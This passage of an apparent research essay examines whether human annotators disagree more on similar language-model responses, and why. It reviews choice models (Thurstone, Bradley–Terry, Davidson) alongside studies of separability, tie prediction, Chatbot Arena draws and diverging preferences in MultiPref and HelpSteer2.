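In the pair with one difference, an annotator only has to see which response is more accurate. In the trade-off pair, the annotator also has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the missing detail. Bradley–Terry gives the same prediction for both pairs. Shubatt and Yang convert the ratio into a choice probability using a curve with an adjustable shape. With the settings from their simulations of lotteries and delayed payments, everyone chooses the better response in the first pair (disagreement of 0), but only 59% do in the trade-off pair (disagreement of 0.48).

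Combining differences into fewer attributes also makes a choice easier. In one of the paper's examples, two options differ by +7, −8 and +4, so the net gap is 3 and the ratio of that gap to the total absolute difference is 0.16. Combining the first two differences gives 0, −1 and +4. The gap is still 3, but the ratio rises to 0.60.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure by having people choose between phone plans with two to four kinds of fees. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on how much money they saved the customer. Each of the 662 problems therefore had a correct answer and a known difference in cost between the plans. Some problems appeared twice, so the researchers could see how often people contradicted themselves.

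People gave inconsistent answers about 5% of the time when one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. In a straight-line fit, the error rate was about 32% at a ratio of 0 and 6% at a ratio of 1, which correspond to a disagreement of roughly 0.44 and 0.11. Fitted response time fell from about 20 seconds to 12 as the ratio rose from 0 to 1. The drift-diffusion model, a standard theory of decision speed, also predicts faster responses for easier choices. People were also more confident when the ratio was high.

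Closeness in value does not explain these results. When Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost between the plans, the ratio's effects on errors and response time stayed the same. They found similar patterns for lotteries and for payments at different dates, but in those cases they had to estimate people's preferences from their choices.

Phone plans are much easier to break down into attributes than text is. The fees are listed as numbers, and everyone agrees that a lower fee is better. An annotator who reads two responses gets no list of attributes, so they have to find the differences before weighing them.

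Surface similarity is also a poor substitute for the denominator of the ratio. The ratio is 1 when one response is more accurate, clearer and more detailed than the other, even if they share no sentences. On this theory, dissimilar responses are hard to compare only when their differences conflict. Edit distance, embedding distance and length difference measure how much two responses differ, but not which response each difference favors. At best, they reflect that more differences leave more room for conflict.

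### Differences that are too small to notice

The ratio can be misleading when differences are tiny. Suppose an annotator very slightly prefers the response in Pair 1 that has a space between "100" and "°C". If the value of the space is 0.01, the gap and the sum of absolute differences are both 0.01, so the ratio is 1. Pair 1 therefore counts as one of the easiest possible choices, although most readers don't notice the difference.

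Shubatt and Yang accept this kind of result for money. In their model, the chance of choosing $5 can jump when the alternative changes from $4.99 to $5.01. People notice a one-cent difference when they see two prices side by side, but they are less likely to notice a missing space in a page of text.

Thurstone's formula can have the same problem. With a gap of 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, it predicts that the better response wins 54% of the time. If ρ rises to 0.9999 because the responses are nearly identical, it predicts that the better response wins almost every time. Thurstone assumed that a judge acts on any perceived difference, however small, and acknowledged that this was probably not quite right for very small differences.

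Both theories need a threshold of noticing. A simple way to add one is to let q be the chance that an annotator notices the difference, and P* the chance that someone who notices it chooses the first response. If everyone else guesses with equal odds, then

P(first response chosen) = q × P* + (1 − q) × 0.5

Suppose P* is 0.95. If only 10% of annotators notice the difference, 54.5% choose the first response and disagreement is 0.50. If 90% notice it, 90.5% do and disagreement falls to 0.17. This would explain the different votes on Pairs 1 and 2 if annotators are more likely to notice a wrong temperature than a missing space, and care about the wrong temperature when they notice it.

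*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum of annotations, from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference. The guesses in this formula belong to the last group. Guesses can also be biased. If annotators who see no difference all choose the response on the left, and the same response is always there, their choices will look like a clear preference. Shuffling the order for each annotator avoids this.

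### When annotators want different things

The formulas so far describe one person who might judge the same pair several times, but annotator disagreement is between different people. As He and Natenzon point out, economists often read a choice share of 60% as the proportion of people who prefer an option, while psychologists read it as the chance that an individual picks it. Thurstone thought his law could also describe a group in which each person judges a pair once, unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

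Annotators of language-model responses may well be split this way, as on Pair 4. If two responses have the same length and amount of detail, different preferences about length can't cause disagreement. The more the responses differ, the more likely they are to differ in something that annotators value differently.

Thurstone's formula can be extended to include taste. Suppose the quality gap varies from person to person, following a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise in each judgment has a standard deviation of σD. The share of the group that chooses the first response is then

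P = Φ(m / √(σD² + τ²))

Taste and noise enter this formula in the same way. In the earlier case with a gap of 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, 87% chose the better response. If the average gap is still 0.5 but individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1, that share falls to 68%, and disagreement rises from 0.23 to 0.44. Many people in the minority are now choosing the response that is better for them.

Shubatt and Yang's ratio doesn't cover this case well, because it assumes it's clear whether more or less of each attribute is better. That is true of fees, where lower is always better, but not of response length. They suggest that a related model by He and Natenzon, which measures distance differently, works better when people disagree about whether an attribute is good or bad.

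Si shows how easily such differences can pass for comparison difficulty. In an experiment with 31 people and 17 snacks, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and only 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. These shares violate strong transitivity. A researcher might conclude that two chocolate snacks are easy to compare and that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, which is just what the theory of similarity predicts. But this mix of people would produce the same shares:

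| Ranking from best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

Nobody in this group finds any choice difficult or ever wavers. They simply disagree about chocolate and fruit.

The snack data support this explanation. Participants compared each snack with the same chocolate bar ten times. Of the 31 participants, 26 never changed their answer for either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of these 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite preferences. Across the experiment, 41.8% of the 680 possible sets of three snacks violated strong transitivity, but differences in taste could account for every violation.

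Si found much the same in a study where people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. About 30% of the sets of three options violated strong transitivity, and differences between people could account for all but 0.1% of the sets. This fit was not guaranteed, because with three options such differences are compatible with only 67% of possible combinations of vote shares, compared with 75% for the most flexible model of comparison difficulty.

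Some patterns cannot be explained without comparison difficulty. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the vote, B beats C with 90%, and A beats C with only 60%. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. At most 10% of people rank B above A and at most 10% rank C above B, so at most 20% can prefer C to A. But 40% chose C over A. Si proves that this pattern is impossible even if people waver, as long as each person's choices depend only on the values of the options.

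The rectangle data do not pass this test. The pooled votes could have come from inmates who each consistently saw certain shapes as larger than others. Because the question has a correct answer, their disagreement can't be a difference in taste, but it could be a stable difference in perception. Shubatt and Yang's evidence is stronger on this point because they assigned the problems at random and counted how often the same person gave different answers to the same problem. People with firm but opposite preferences would each have given the same answer every time.

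Comparison difficulty is therefore real. But if annotators disagreed more on dissimilar responses, that would be weak evidence for it unless they also contradicted themselves when they saw the same pair again.

### What the theories predict

As two responses become less similar, annotators tend to be more likely to notice a difference, and the average quality gap tends to grow. Both changes lower disagreement. However, the comparison also tends to become noisier and annotators' tastes tend to spread out, which raises disagreement. The overall effect depends on the relative size of these changes.

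A made-up example shows how much this matters. The distance s between two responses runs from 0, for identical responses, to 1, for entirely different ones. Suppose that the chance of noticing a difference is 1 − e^(−10s), that σA = σB = 1 and ρ = 1 − s, and that tastes have a standard deviation of s. The table compares an average gap fixed at 0.5 with one that grows with distance, as the smoothness argument assumes.

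| Distance s | Chance of noticing | Disagreement with a gap of 0.5 | Disagreement with a gap of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The last column of the table gives the prediction for the raw correlation between similarity and disagreement. If the quality gap tends to grow quickly enough as responses become less similar, annotators will disagree more on similar pairs than on dissimilar ones. The correlation is likely to be weaker in real data than in the table, because dissimilar responses can also be equally good. It could vanish or reverse if annotators' tastes are sharply divided, or if the quality gap hardly grows as responses become less similar.

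If the quality gap is held fixed, however, greater similarity should mean less disagreement on pairs whose differences annotators notice, because annotators have fewer trade-offs to make and fewer differences on which their tastes can conflict. Tversky and Russo found this effect with rectangles.

To test this, researchers need an estimate of the quality gap between two responses that doesn't come from the votes they want to explain. A Bradley–Terry score fitted to a single pair only restates the votes on that pair, so controlling for it leaves nothing for similarity to predict. Researchers can do better by using tasks with known answers, separate quality ratings from other people, or scores based on how each response did against other responses. The last option still requires assuming that the other comparisons were about equally hard.

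Disagreement in the column with a fixed gap is also U-shaped. It is high for nearly identical responses because few annotators see the difference, and high again for very different ones because annotators have to weigh trade-offs and their tastes differ. It is lowest in between, where annotators can see the difference and have little else to weigh. The position of the low point depends on the made-up numbers, and a difference as obvious as a wrong temperature in a short sentence could move it very close to zero distance.

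A single correlation coefficient can miss a U-shape because its two sides partly cancel out. A dataset without near-duplicate pairs might contain only the right-hand side of the U, where disagreement rises with distance at a fixed gap.

Much of the left-hand side may also disappear if annotators can declare a tie. In the first row of the table, 82% of annotators don't notice the difference. If they all declare a tie instead of guessing, disagreement will fall from 0.48 to 0.30. The same nearly identical responses would then look much more contentious in a dataset with forced choices than in one that allows ties.

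## Evidence that similar responses get less consistent judgments

To test directly whether similarity predicts disagreement, researchers would need several votes on each of many preference pairs, a measure of how alike the responses are, and a separate estimate of the gap in their quality. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run this test on language-model responses. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as whether a rater keeps favoring the same model or how often comparisons end in ties. Most of these studies don't separate similar text from similar quality.

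### Separability

Two models may answer one prompt almost identically and another very differently. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposed a score called separability, which estimates how easily two models' sets of responses to a prompt can be told apart. The score is meant to find prompts worth showing to human raters, so it doesn't use their votes.

The calculation starts with five sampled responses from each model. Comparing every response from model A with every response from model B gives 25 similarity scores, and their average is the cross-similarity S(A,B). The average similarity among model A's own responses is its self-similarity, S(A,A), and S(B,B) is the same for model B. Then

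separability = max(S(A,A), S(B,B)) − S(A,B)

Any similarity measure can be used. Ghosh and colleagues mostly used BERTScore with a penalty for unequal lengths, and BLEU for translations, and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. They describe four situations that cover 97.5% of the roughly 30,000 cases in their experiments. The values in this table are made up to illustrate them:

| Responses | S(A,A) | S(B,B) | S(A,B) | Separability |
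|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model repeats itself, but the two models differ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Model A repeats itself, model B varies | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both models vary widely | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All responses are alike | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Separability is high only if at least one model gives similar answers each time and the other model's answers differ from those. It is low when all the responses are alike, or when both models vary so much that neither has a recognizable way of answering.

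To test the score, Ghosh and colleagues hired 30 native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater read a text and then five pairs of summaries, with one summary from each model in every pair. For each pair, the rater chose a summary or "no preference". The study had four settings:

| Models | Texts | Average separability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | News articles | Low (about 0.2) |
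| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | Dialogues | Medium |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | Dialogues | Medium |
| GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL | News articles | High (about 0.7) |

With 50 texts per setting and three raters per text, this produced 600 rating sets of five judgments each. A set's consistency is 0 if the rater chose each model at least once. Otherwise, it is the share of the five pairs on which the rater had a preference. For example, choosing model B four times and "no preference" once scores 0.8, while choosing model B four times and model A once scores 0.

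Average consistency across all 600 rating sets rose with separability. Most sets with a separability of up to 0.2 had a consistency of 0, while at about 0.4, fewer than half did in every setting. On the news articles, raters chose the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time.

This measure of consistency is strict. A rater who flipped a coin for every pair would score 0 about 94% of the time, but a rater with an 87% chance of choosing model B each time would still score 0 about half the time. Most sets can therefore be inconsistent even when raters strongly favor one model. Five answers of "no preference" also score 0, although that rater answered the same way every time and may have seen no difference.

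### What separability leaves out

The study tested whether one rater keeps favoring the same model across different samples. Disagreement is between different people judging the same pair, so consistent raters can still disagree. Suppose half of the raters always prefer the shorter summary, half always prefer the longer one, and model A always writes the shorter one. Every rating set is then perfectly consistent, but disagreement on every pair is 0.50. Ghosh and colleagues predicted that individual raters would be consistent at high separability but would not necessarily agree with each other.

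A rater can also switch models for good reasons. In one of the study's low-separability dialogues, Ursula says she got 93 on her French exam, and Vaughn admits that he got 65. Vaughn's mark appears in all three example summaries from one model but in only one of the three from the other. A rater who wants that detail will clearly prefer a summary that includes it over one that doesn't, but might choose either model when both summaries include it. This rater would look inconsistent despite being sure about what makes a good summary.

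Separability can be low even when the two summaries in a pair are not similar. If both models' outputs vary widely, the summaries may have little in common, and the rater's choice depends on which samples are drawn. The study compared consistency with separability, not with the similarity of the summaries raters saw, so its results don't show how much of the effect comes from similarity and how much from variation in each model's outputs.

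Similarity is also confounded with quality. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL differ in architecture and ability, and raters judged them more consistently than the other model pairs even where separability was low. This suggests that a quality gap helps raters regardless of how different the texts are. The trend also appeared within each setting, where the two models stay the same, but this doesn't fully rule out the confound. If a model gets one article wrong, its summaries of that article become both worse and less like the other model's.

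Ghosh and colleagues repeated the test with three language-model judges, which had to choose a winner every time. The judges were also more consistent at higher separability overall, but they were inconsistent on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B even at high separability. They always chose GPT-3.5 over FLAN-T5-XXL, whereas people sometimes preferred FLAN-T5-XXL. Two of the three judges were GPT models, so they may have favored a related model.

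The researchers also used separability to adjust Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a model's rating and a loss lowers it. They multiplied the size of each change by

weight = 2 / (1 + exp(−6 × (separability − 0.4)))

A comparison with a separability of 0.4 keeps its normal weight, while one at 0.1 gets 0.28 times that weight and one at 0.7 gets 1.72 times. This weighting narrowed the gaps between the models' ratings, but there was no known true ranking to check the result against. Ghosh and colleagues call it a pilot and warn against discarding low-separability prompts altogether, since a prompt on which two models perform alike still provides information about them.

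### Token probabilities and ties

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, also wanted to save annotators from unproductive comparisons. They ranked pairs by how different the two models' responses were, so that annotators would first see the pairs least likely to end in a tie.

They decided against BLEU and ROUGE because responses can share most of their words and differ greatly in quality, or share few words and be equally good. Their examples come from a task in which models write a sentence using given words:

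| Required words | Response A | Response B | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, sit, table | A man sits at a table in a kitchen. | The kitchen sits at the table. | Clear preference for A |
| jump, pool, swimsuit | A girl in a swimsuit jumps into a pool. | Jumping into a swimming pool without a swimsuit is a bad idea. | Tie |

The two kitchen sentences share half of their distinct words, while the two pool sentences share only 31%. Ranking the pairs by word overlap would therefore place the pool sentences as the easier pair to judge, although the kitchen sentences are much easier.

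Boubdir and colleagues instead used the probability that each model gave to each token of its own response. They divided these probabilities by their sum, so that each response's values add up to 1, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL = Σ pᵢ(A) × log(pᵢ(A) / pᵢ(B))

Here pᵢ(A) is the rescaled probability of the token at position i in model A's response, and pᵢ(B) is the same for model B. The formula compares the probabilities at each position without checking whether the tokens are the same. If two models give the same two-token answer, but model A's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and model B's are both 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. Two entirely different texts can have a divergence of zero. The formula therefore measures differences in how each model's confidence rises and falls over its response, not surface similarity.

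It still predicted ties in some cases. The table shows how the number of ties in the highest-scoring fifth of pairs differed from the number in a random selection. Cross-entropy is a related measure based on the same probabilities.

| Models | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion and 3 billion parameters | −55% | −51% |
| Dolly, 12 billion and 7 billion parameters | −22% | −7% |
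| Flan-T5 (11 billion) and Dolly (12 billion) | +1% | −10% |

These changes are relative, so if 40% of random Flan-T5 pairs ended in a tie, about 18% of pairs in the top fifth by KL divergence would. The top half had 49% fewer ties than a random half, so it contained about a quarter of all ties.

The result for Flan-T5 is large, but it may not carry over to longer answers. The Flan-T5 models always gave their most likely response, and some prompts were common-sense questions with one right answer. Both sizes may often have given the same answer with high confidence, which would make ties easy to predict. Results for models from different families were mixed. KL divergence did no better than random selection for Flan-T5 and Dolly, but it reduced ties between MPT-7B and Falcon-7B more than cross-entropy did. Boubdir and colleagues point out that comparisons across families had fewer ties to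 begin with, because the models' performance differed more.

Up to ten annotators took part in each experiment, and they agreed about 70% of the time. Boubdir and colleagues recorded a tie when annotators chose "both good" or "both bad", or when the votes were evenly or almost evenly split. These ties therefore include both pairs that people agreed were equal and pairs on which they strongly disagreed. A fall in ties could mean less disagreement, fewer pairs of similar quality, or both.

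### Similar quality without similar text

Researchers usually attribute differences in annotator agreement between pairs to quality. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that agreement on summaries depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality. They give two examples from the data collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each with 22 votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, both of which ask whether the writer should revisit childhood places or see new ones. On a post about dating a married man, all 22 annotators chose the summary that explains he is separated from his wife over one that leaves this out and ends with "Help me please."

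In these examples, the pair with more similar text is also closer in quality. The road-trip summaries share about 55% of their distinct words, compared with 33% for the summaries about dating. But Gooding and Mansoor chose the examples to illustrate agreement and did not measure similarity, and two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

The agreement rates cited from the original project have the same ambiguity. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from one model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a weaker model's summary with one written by a person.

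After the researchers discussed their choices, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many of the original disagreements were over hard comparisons, where one person noticed something another missed. Some people may have deferred to their colleagues, but if most of the disagreements had come from differences in taste, discussion should have resolved fewer of them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who looked back and forth between the responses at least twice also disagreed more often, which could be because the comparisons were difficult, but could have other causes.

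Other studies show that annotators can agree less when responses are close in quality, but they don't show whether similar text has the same effect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, for example, agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only one strong, one average and one weak system. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many judgments of alternative answers to open-ended questions and found pairs on which annotators split their votes almost evenly across all the options, but such answers can be equally good without being alike.

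Low-agreement pairs can still be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The model trained only on the pairs with the least agreement learned slowly and did clearly worse than the others on a test set. But the most accurate model was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels rather than only those with the most agreement. If annotators do disagree more on similar responses, dropping all similar pairs from a training set could remove useful examples along with the noise.

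### Draws in Chatbot Arena

Votes from Chatbot Arena show more clearly that ties depend on the prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analyzed three of its datasets, with about 160,000 votes in total. In each dataset, 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Lee's median tie rate of 11.4% is much lower, possibly because studies differ in which votes they count as ties.

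Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 5. The easiest prompts were 1.37 times as likely as other prompts to end in a draw, and the most objective ones were 1.35 times as likely. Only the most subjective prompts, rated 5, were clearly less likely to produce draws.

Tang and colleagues suggest that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that two models are more likely to give the same answer when a question has only one correct answer. Similar responses might therefore explain some of the draws, but the study did not measure response similarity. Both models may give the right answer in nearly the same words, as in Pair 1, or phrase it differently, as in Pair 3.

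Draw rates varied little with how close the two models' overall ratings were. They were slightly lower only in the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend mostly on the prompt rather than on whether the models are equally strong. Lee found a stronger relationship, with ties nearly twice as common as usual between models with nearly even win rates.

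A weak relationship with ratings doesn't mean that ties are unrelated to quality. A rating averages a model's results over thousands of prompts, and two models with the same rating can give very different responses to any one of them. Standard models of ties also predict a weak effect. In Davidson's model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, the chance of a tie is

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

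where d is the difference between the two models' scores and ν is a measure of how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal. If d is 1, so that the better model wins 73% of the votes that aren't ties, the chance of a tie only falls to 31%. Even at a difference of 2, it is still 24%.

However, differences in score do not fully explain how often two models tie. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) applied models of this kind to Chatbot Arena votes with a single value of ν for every pair of models. The errors in the fitted ties were above 10%, but fell by two orders of magnitude when they let ν vary between pairs. Similar responses are an obvious candidate for why some pairs tie more often than their score difference predicts, but Ameli and colleagues did not measure text similarity.

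### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did measure it, and their study comes closest to the missing regression. They began with 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models and asked whether votes between closely related models follow the Bradley–Terry scores. If p is the share of votes for model A after ties are removed, their model is

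log(p / (1 − p)) = k × (score of A − score of B)

Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets k to 1 for every pair. A larger k means the votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. The table shows estimates of k relative to unrelated models, and of how readily voters declare ties, which corresponds to ν in Davidson's model.

| Relationship | k | Tendency to tie |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.40 |
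| Different sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Unrelated models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Voters therefore declared more ties between related models, but their votes were more lopsided when they did choose a winner. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against shared opponents.

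Related models also write alike, so Bakshi and colleagues replaced the family relationships with measures of text similarity, averaged over all the prompts on which two models met. Their main measure was overlap in wording, weighted toward rare words. In a dataset from 2025, an increase of one standard deviation in this overlap multiplied k by 1.12, compared with 1.06 or 1.07 for embedding similarity. Greater differences in length went with less decisive votes (a factor of 0.92). Ties were also more common between models with similar wording (a correlation between 0.36 and 0.43).

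Thurstone's formula predicts this pattern when the quality gap is held fixed and errors about similar options cancel out. If errors about unrelated models are uncorrelated, the estimates of k imply a ρ of 0.47 for versions of one model and 0.20 for other models from the same lab. Both are positive, like the 0.82 implied by Tversky and Russo's rectangles, but much smaller. The result also supports the idea that many of the votes from people who see no difference go to a tie option when there is one.

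*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also separates near-ties from pairs whose difference annotators miss because of limited attention. Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention should make votes between similar models less decisive, but they found the opposite. However, Chatbot Arena lets voters declare a tie. If people who miss the difference mostly declare ties, the remaining votes come from people who noticed it, and those votes can be decisive.

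These effects would change disagreement very little. Suppose 35% of the votes between two unrelated models are ties and the better model wins 60% of the rest. If all of those votes had been on one pair of responses, disagreement would be 0.66. For two versions of one model with the same difference in score, a tie rate of 44% and a k of 1.37 would give 0.64. Without the ties, disagreement would be 0.48 for the unrelated models and 0.46 for the two versions. Related models also tend to have closer scores, which raises disagreement.

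More importantly, Bakshi and colleagues could not measure disagreement on individual pairs, because each Chatbot Arena comparison has one vote. A new version of a model might be slightly better than the old one on almost every prompt, while two unrelated models might each be better on some prompts. Votes pooled over prompts would then be more one-sided for the related models even if similarity had no effect on how people judge a single pair. The estimates stayed above 1 when the researchers let scores differ across 20 topics, but prompts within a topic can still vary a great deal.

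In PRISM, each participant rated up to four responses to their own prompt. After adjusting for each model's average rating, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of one model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Shared rating errors would produce this pattern, but so would responses that really were good or bad together, for example because both misunderstood the question. The 0.50 figure also comes from only two pairs of models.

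The researchers also looked at 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from the *Learning to summarize from human feedback* project. Many of these summaries appeared in several comparisons, so the researchers could estimate the quality of individual summaries and not just of models, which comes closer to holding the quality gap fixed. Pairs of model-written summaries with more similar embeddings got less decisive votes, the opposite of the Chatbot Arena result. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied k by about 0.93. People were also less confident when comparing two samples from the same model than the estimated quality gap predicted.

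One possible explanation is that the summary analysis had no category for ties, so guesses by people who saw no difference would have counted as real choices. The Chatbot Arena analysis also averaged similarity over all the prompts on which two models met, whereas the summary analysis used the similarity of the two texts being compared. The summaries also date from 2020. Bakshi and colleagues consider their test of samples from the same model inconclusive, partly because the estimate for such pairs fell almost to zero when they analyzed only the data used to train the original reward models.

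### Data for a direct test

MultiPref is the most promising existing dataset for the missing regression. One analysis of it already includes response similarity, but for a different purpose. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system that decides which pairs to send to human annotators and which to a language model. The system counts how many of the pairs sent to people have certain features, such as a long prompt or similar responses, and predicts how well a reward model trained on the mix of labels will perform. In MultiPref, a mix with human labels on about 37% of the pairs outperformed human labels on all of them.

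Miranda reports that human labels were most useful for prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests, but gives no effect size for similarity. Even a large effect would not show that people disagree on similar responses, because it could also occur if the language model judges such pairs badly or the reward model learns more from them.

The regression may be missing partly because there is little suitable data. Besides MultiPref, Jha could use only the human judgments from MT-Bench, a small chatbot test. Both the benchmark's creators and outside experts had labeled 292 of its items. The public version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contains only averaged scores, with no record of who gave them.

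MultiPref has four labels on every pair. According to Bakshi and colleagues, it covers all 21 combinations of six models, including each model paired with itself, with about 500 comparisons for each. Around 3,000 comparisons are therefore between two responses from the same model, which should include some of the most similar pairs. Four labels are too few to measure disagreement on a single pair precisely, but averages over many pairs are much more reliable. With 500 pairs in each of two groups, researchers could usually detect a difference in disagreement of about 0.05. They would still need a separate estimate of the quality gap between responses.

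## Disagreement over responses that differ clearly in length or style

The main evidence that annotators often disagree about responses that are easy to tell apart also draws on MultiPref. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators preferred different responses in some pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The most common cause was length, with some annotators preferring the longer response and others the shorter one.

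### Causes of diverging preferences

In MultiPref, four annotators directly compared the two responses in each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues derived each annotator's preference from the difference between their two ratings. They counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

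By their definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues drew up ten possible causes from a sample of 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset and could give a pair more than one cause. The coders agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. These were the most common causes:

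| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. The first response covers a list of factors in 356 words, and the second answers in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. With a sample of 50 pairs, the 38% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the exact order of the causes is uncertain.

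The conclusion that most disagreements come from taste rather than error rests on the researchers' own judgments, and a large difference in length is easy to offer as an explanation afterwards. A similar analysis in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) found clear mistakes as well as differences in taste, such as a preference for a professional or a casual tone. It also found pairs where annotators focused on different flaws, such as when one response was incomplete and the other contained misinformation. This is the kind of trade-off Shubatt and Yang describe, and it could divide people who want the same things. Other choices may reflect no preference at all, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, so researchers would need repeat judgments to show that the opposing choices are stable.

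The way researchers ask for judgments also affects which pairs look contentious. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators on a graduate course judge 720 pairs. Each pair went to two annotators, who judged it twice, once by rating each response and once by choosing between them. Disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and only about a quarter of the most contentious items were the same in both.

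If disagreement depends this much on the format, no measure of the text alone can predict it well. However, two annotators are too few to measure disagreement on a single pair, so the correlation would have been low even if some pairs really were more contentious than others.

### What the study leaves out

Zhang and colleagues did not count a pair as diverging if every annotator declared a tie or had only a slight preference. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and two slightly prefer the second, disagreement is 0.50, but the pair is excluded. If three annotators strongly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the pair counts as diverging, although disagreement is only 0.38.

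This rule makes sense for a study of opposing tastes, especially since people repeat slight preferences less reliably. But it probably removes most near-identical pairs. Hardly anyone would call one response in Pair 1 much better than the other. The study therefore can't show whether annotators agree more or less on near-identical pairs than on others.

The study also lacks a base rate, because Zhang and colleagues coded only the pairs on which preferences diverged. Researchers can't tell whether length difference predicts disagreement without knowing how often the remaining pairs differ clearly in length. The table shows three possibilities for MultiPref, assuming that 38% of diverging pairs have a clear length difference.

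| Other pairs with a clear length difference | Divergence rate with a clear length difference | Divergence rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 56% | 33% |
| 38% | 39% | 39% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% |

The published figures are compatible with all three. Verbosity could be the most common cause of disagreement even if annotators agreed more on pairs of responses that differ greatly in length than on other pairs.

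Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that included pairs on which annotators agreed. They checked whether a small difference in reward-model scores could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences, as it should if people disagree mainly when two responses are about equally good. But across eight tests of models that give each response a single score, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

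Ties may be part of the reason. The reward models gave smaller score differences to pairs that most annotators considered tied, and those pairs generally don't count as diverging. Small quality gaps could therefore still lead annotators to guess when they have to choose, but the result shows that a small gap is a poor predictor of strong, opposing preferences.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both the average value of a response and how much annotators' opinions of it vary. During training, they combined these predictions with Thurstone's formula. They reasoned that annotators judge similar responses alike, so they set the correlation ρ from the share of annotators who declared a tie. The AUC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the text partly predicts how much opinions will vary.

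### Why length can have the opposite effect

Annotators may disagree less as edit or embedding distance grows, if the quality gap tends to grow with it. A larger difference in length could increase disagreement, because people prefer different lengths. On Pair 4, people who want only the boiling point would still disagree with people who want an explanation, even if the difference in length were more obvious.

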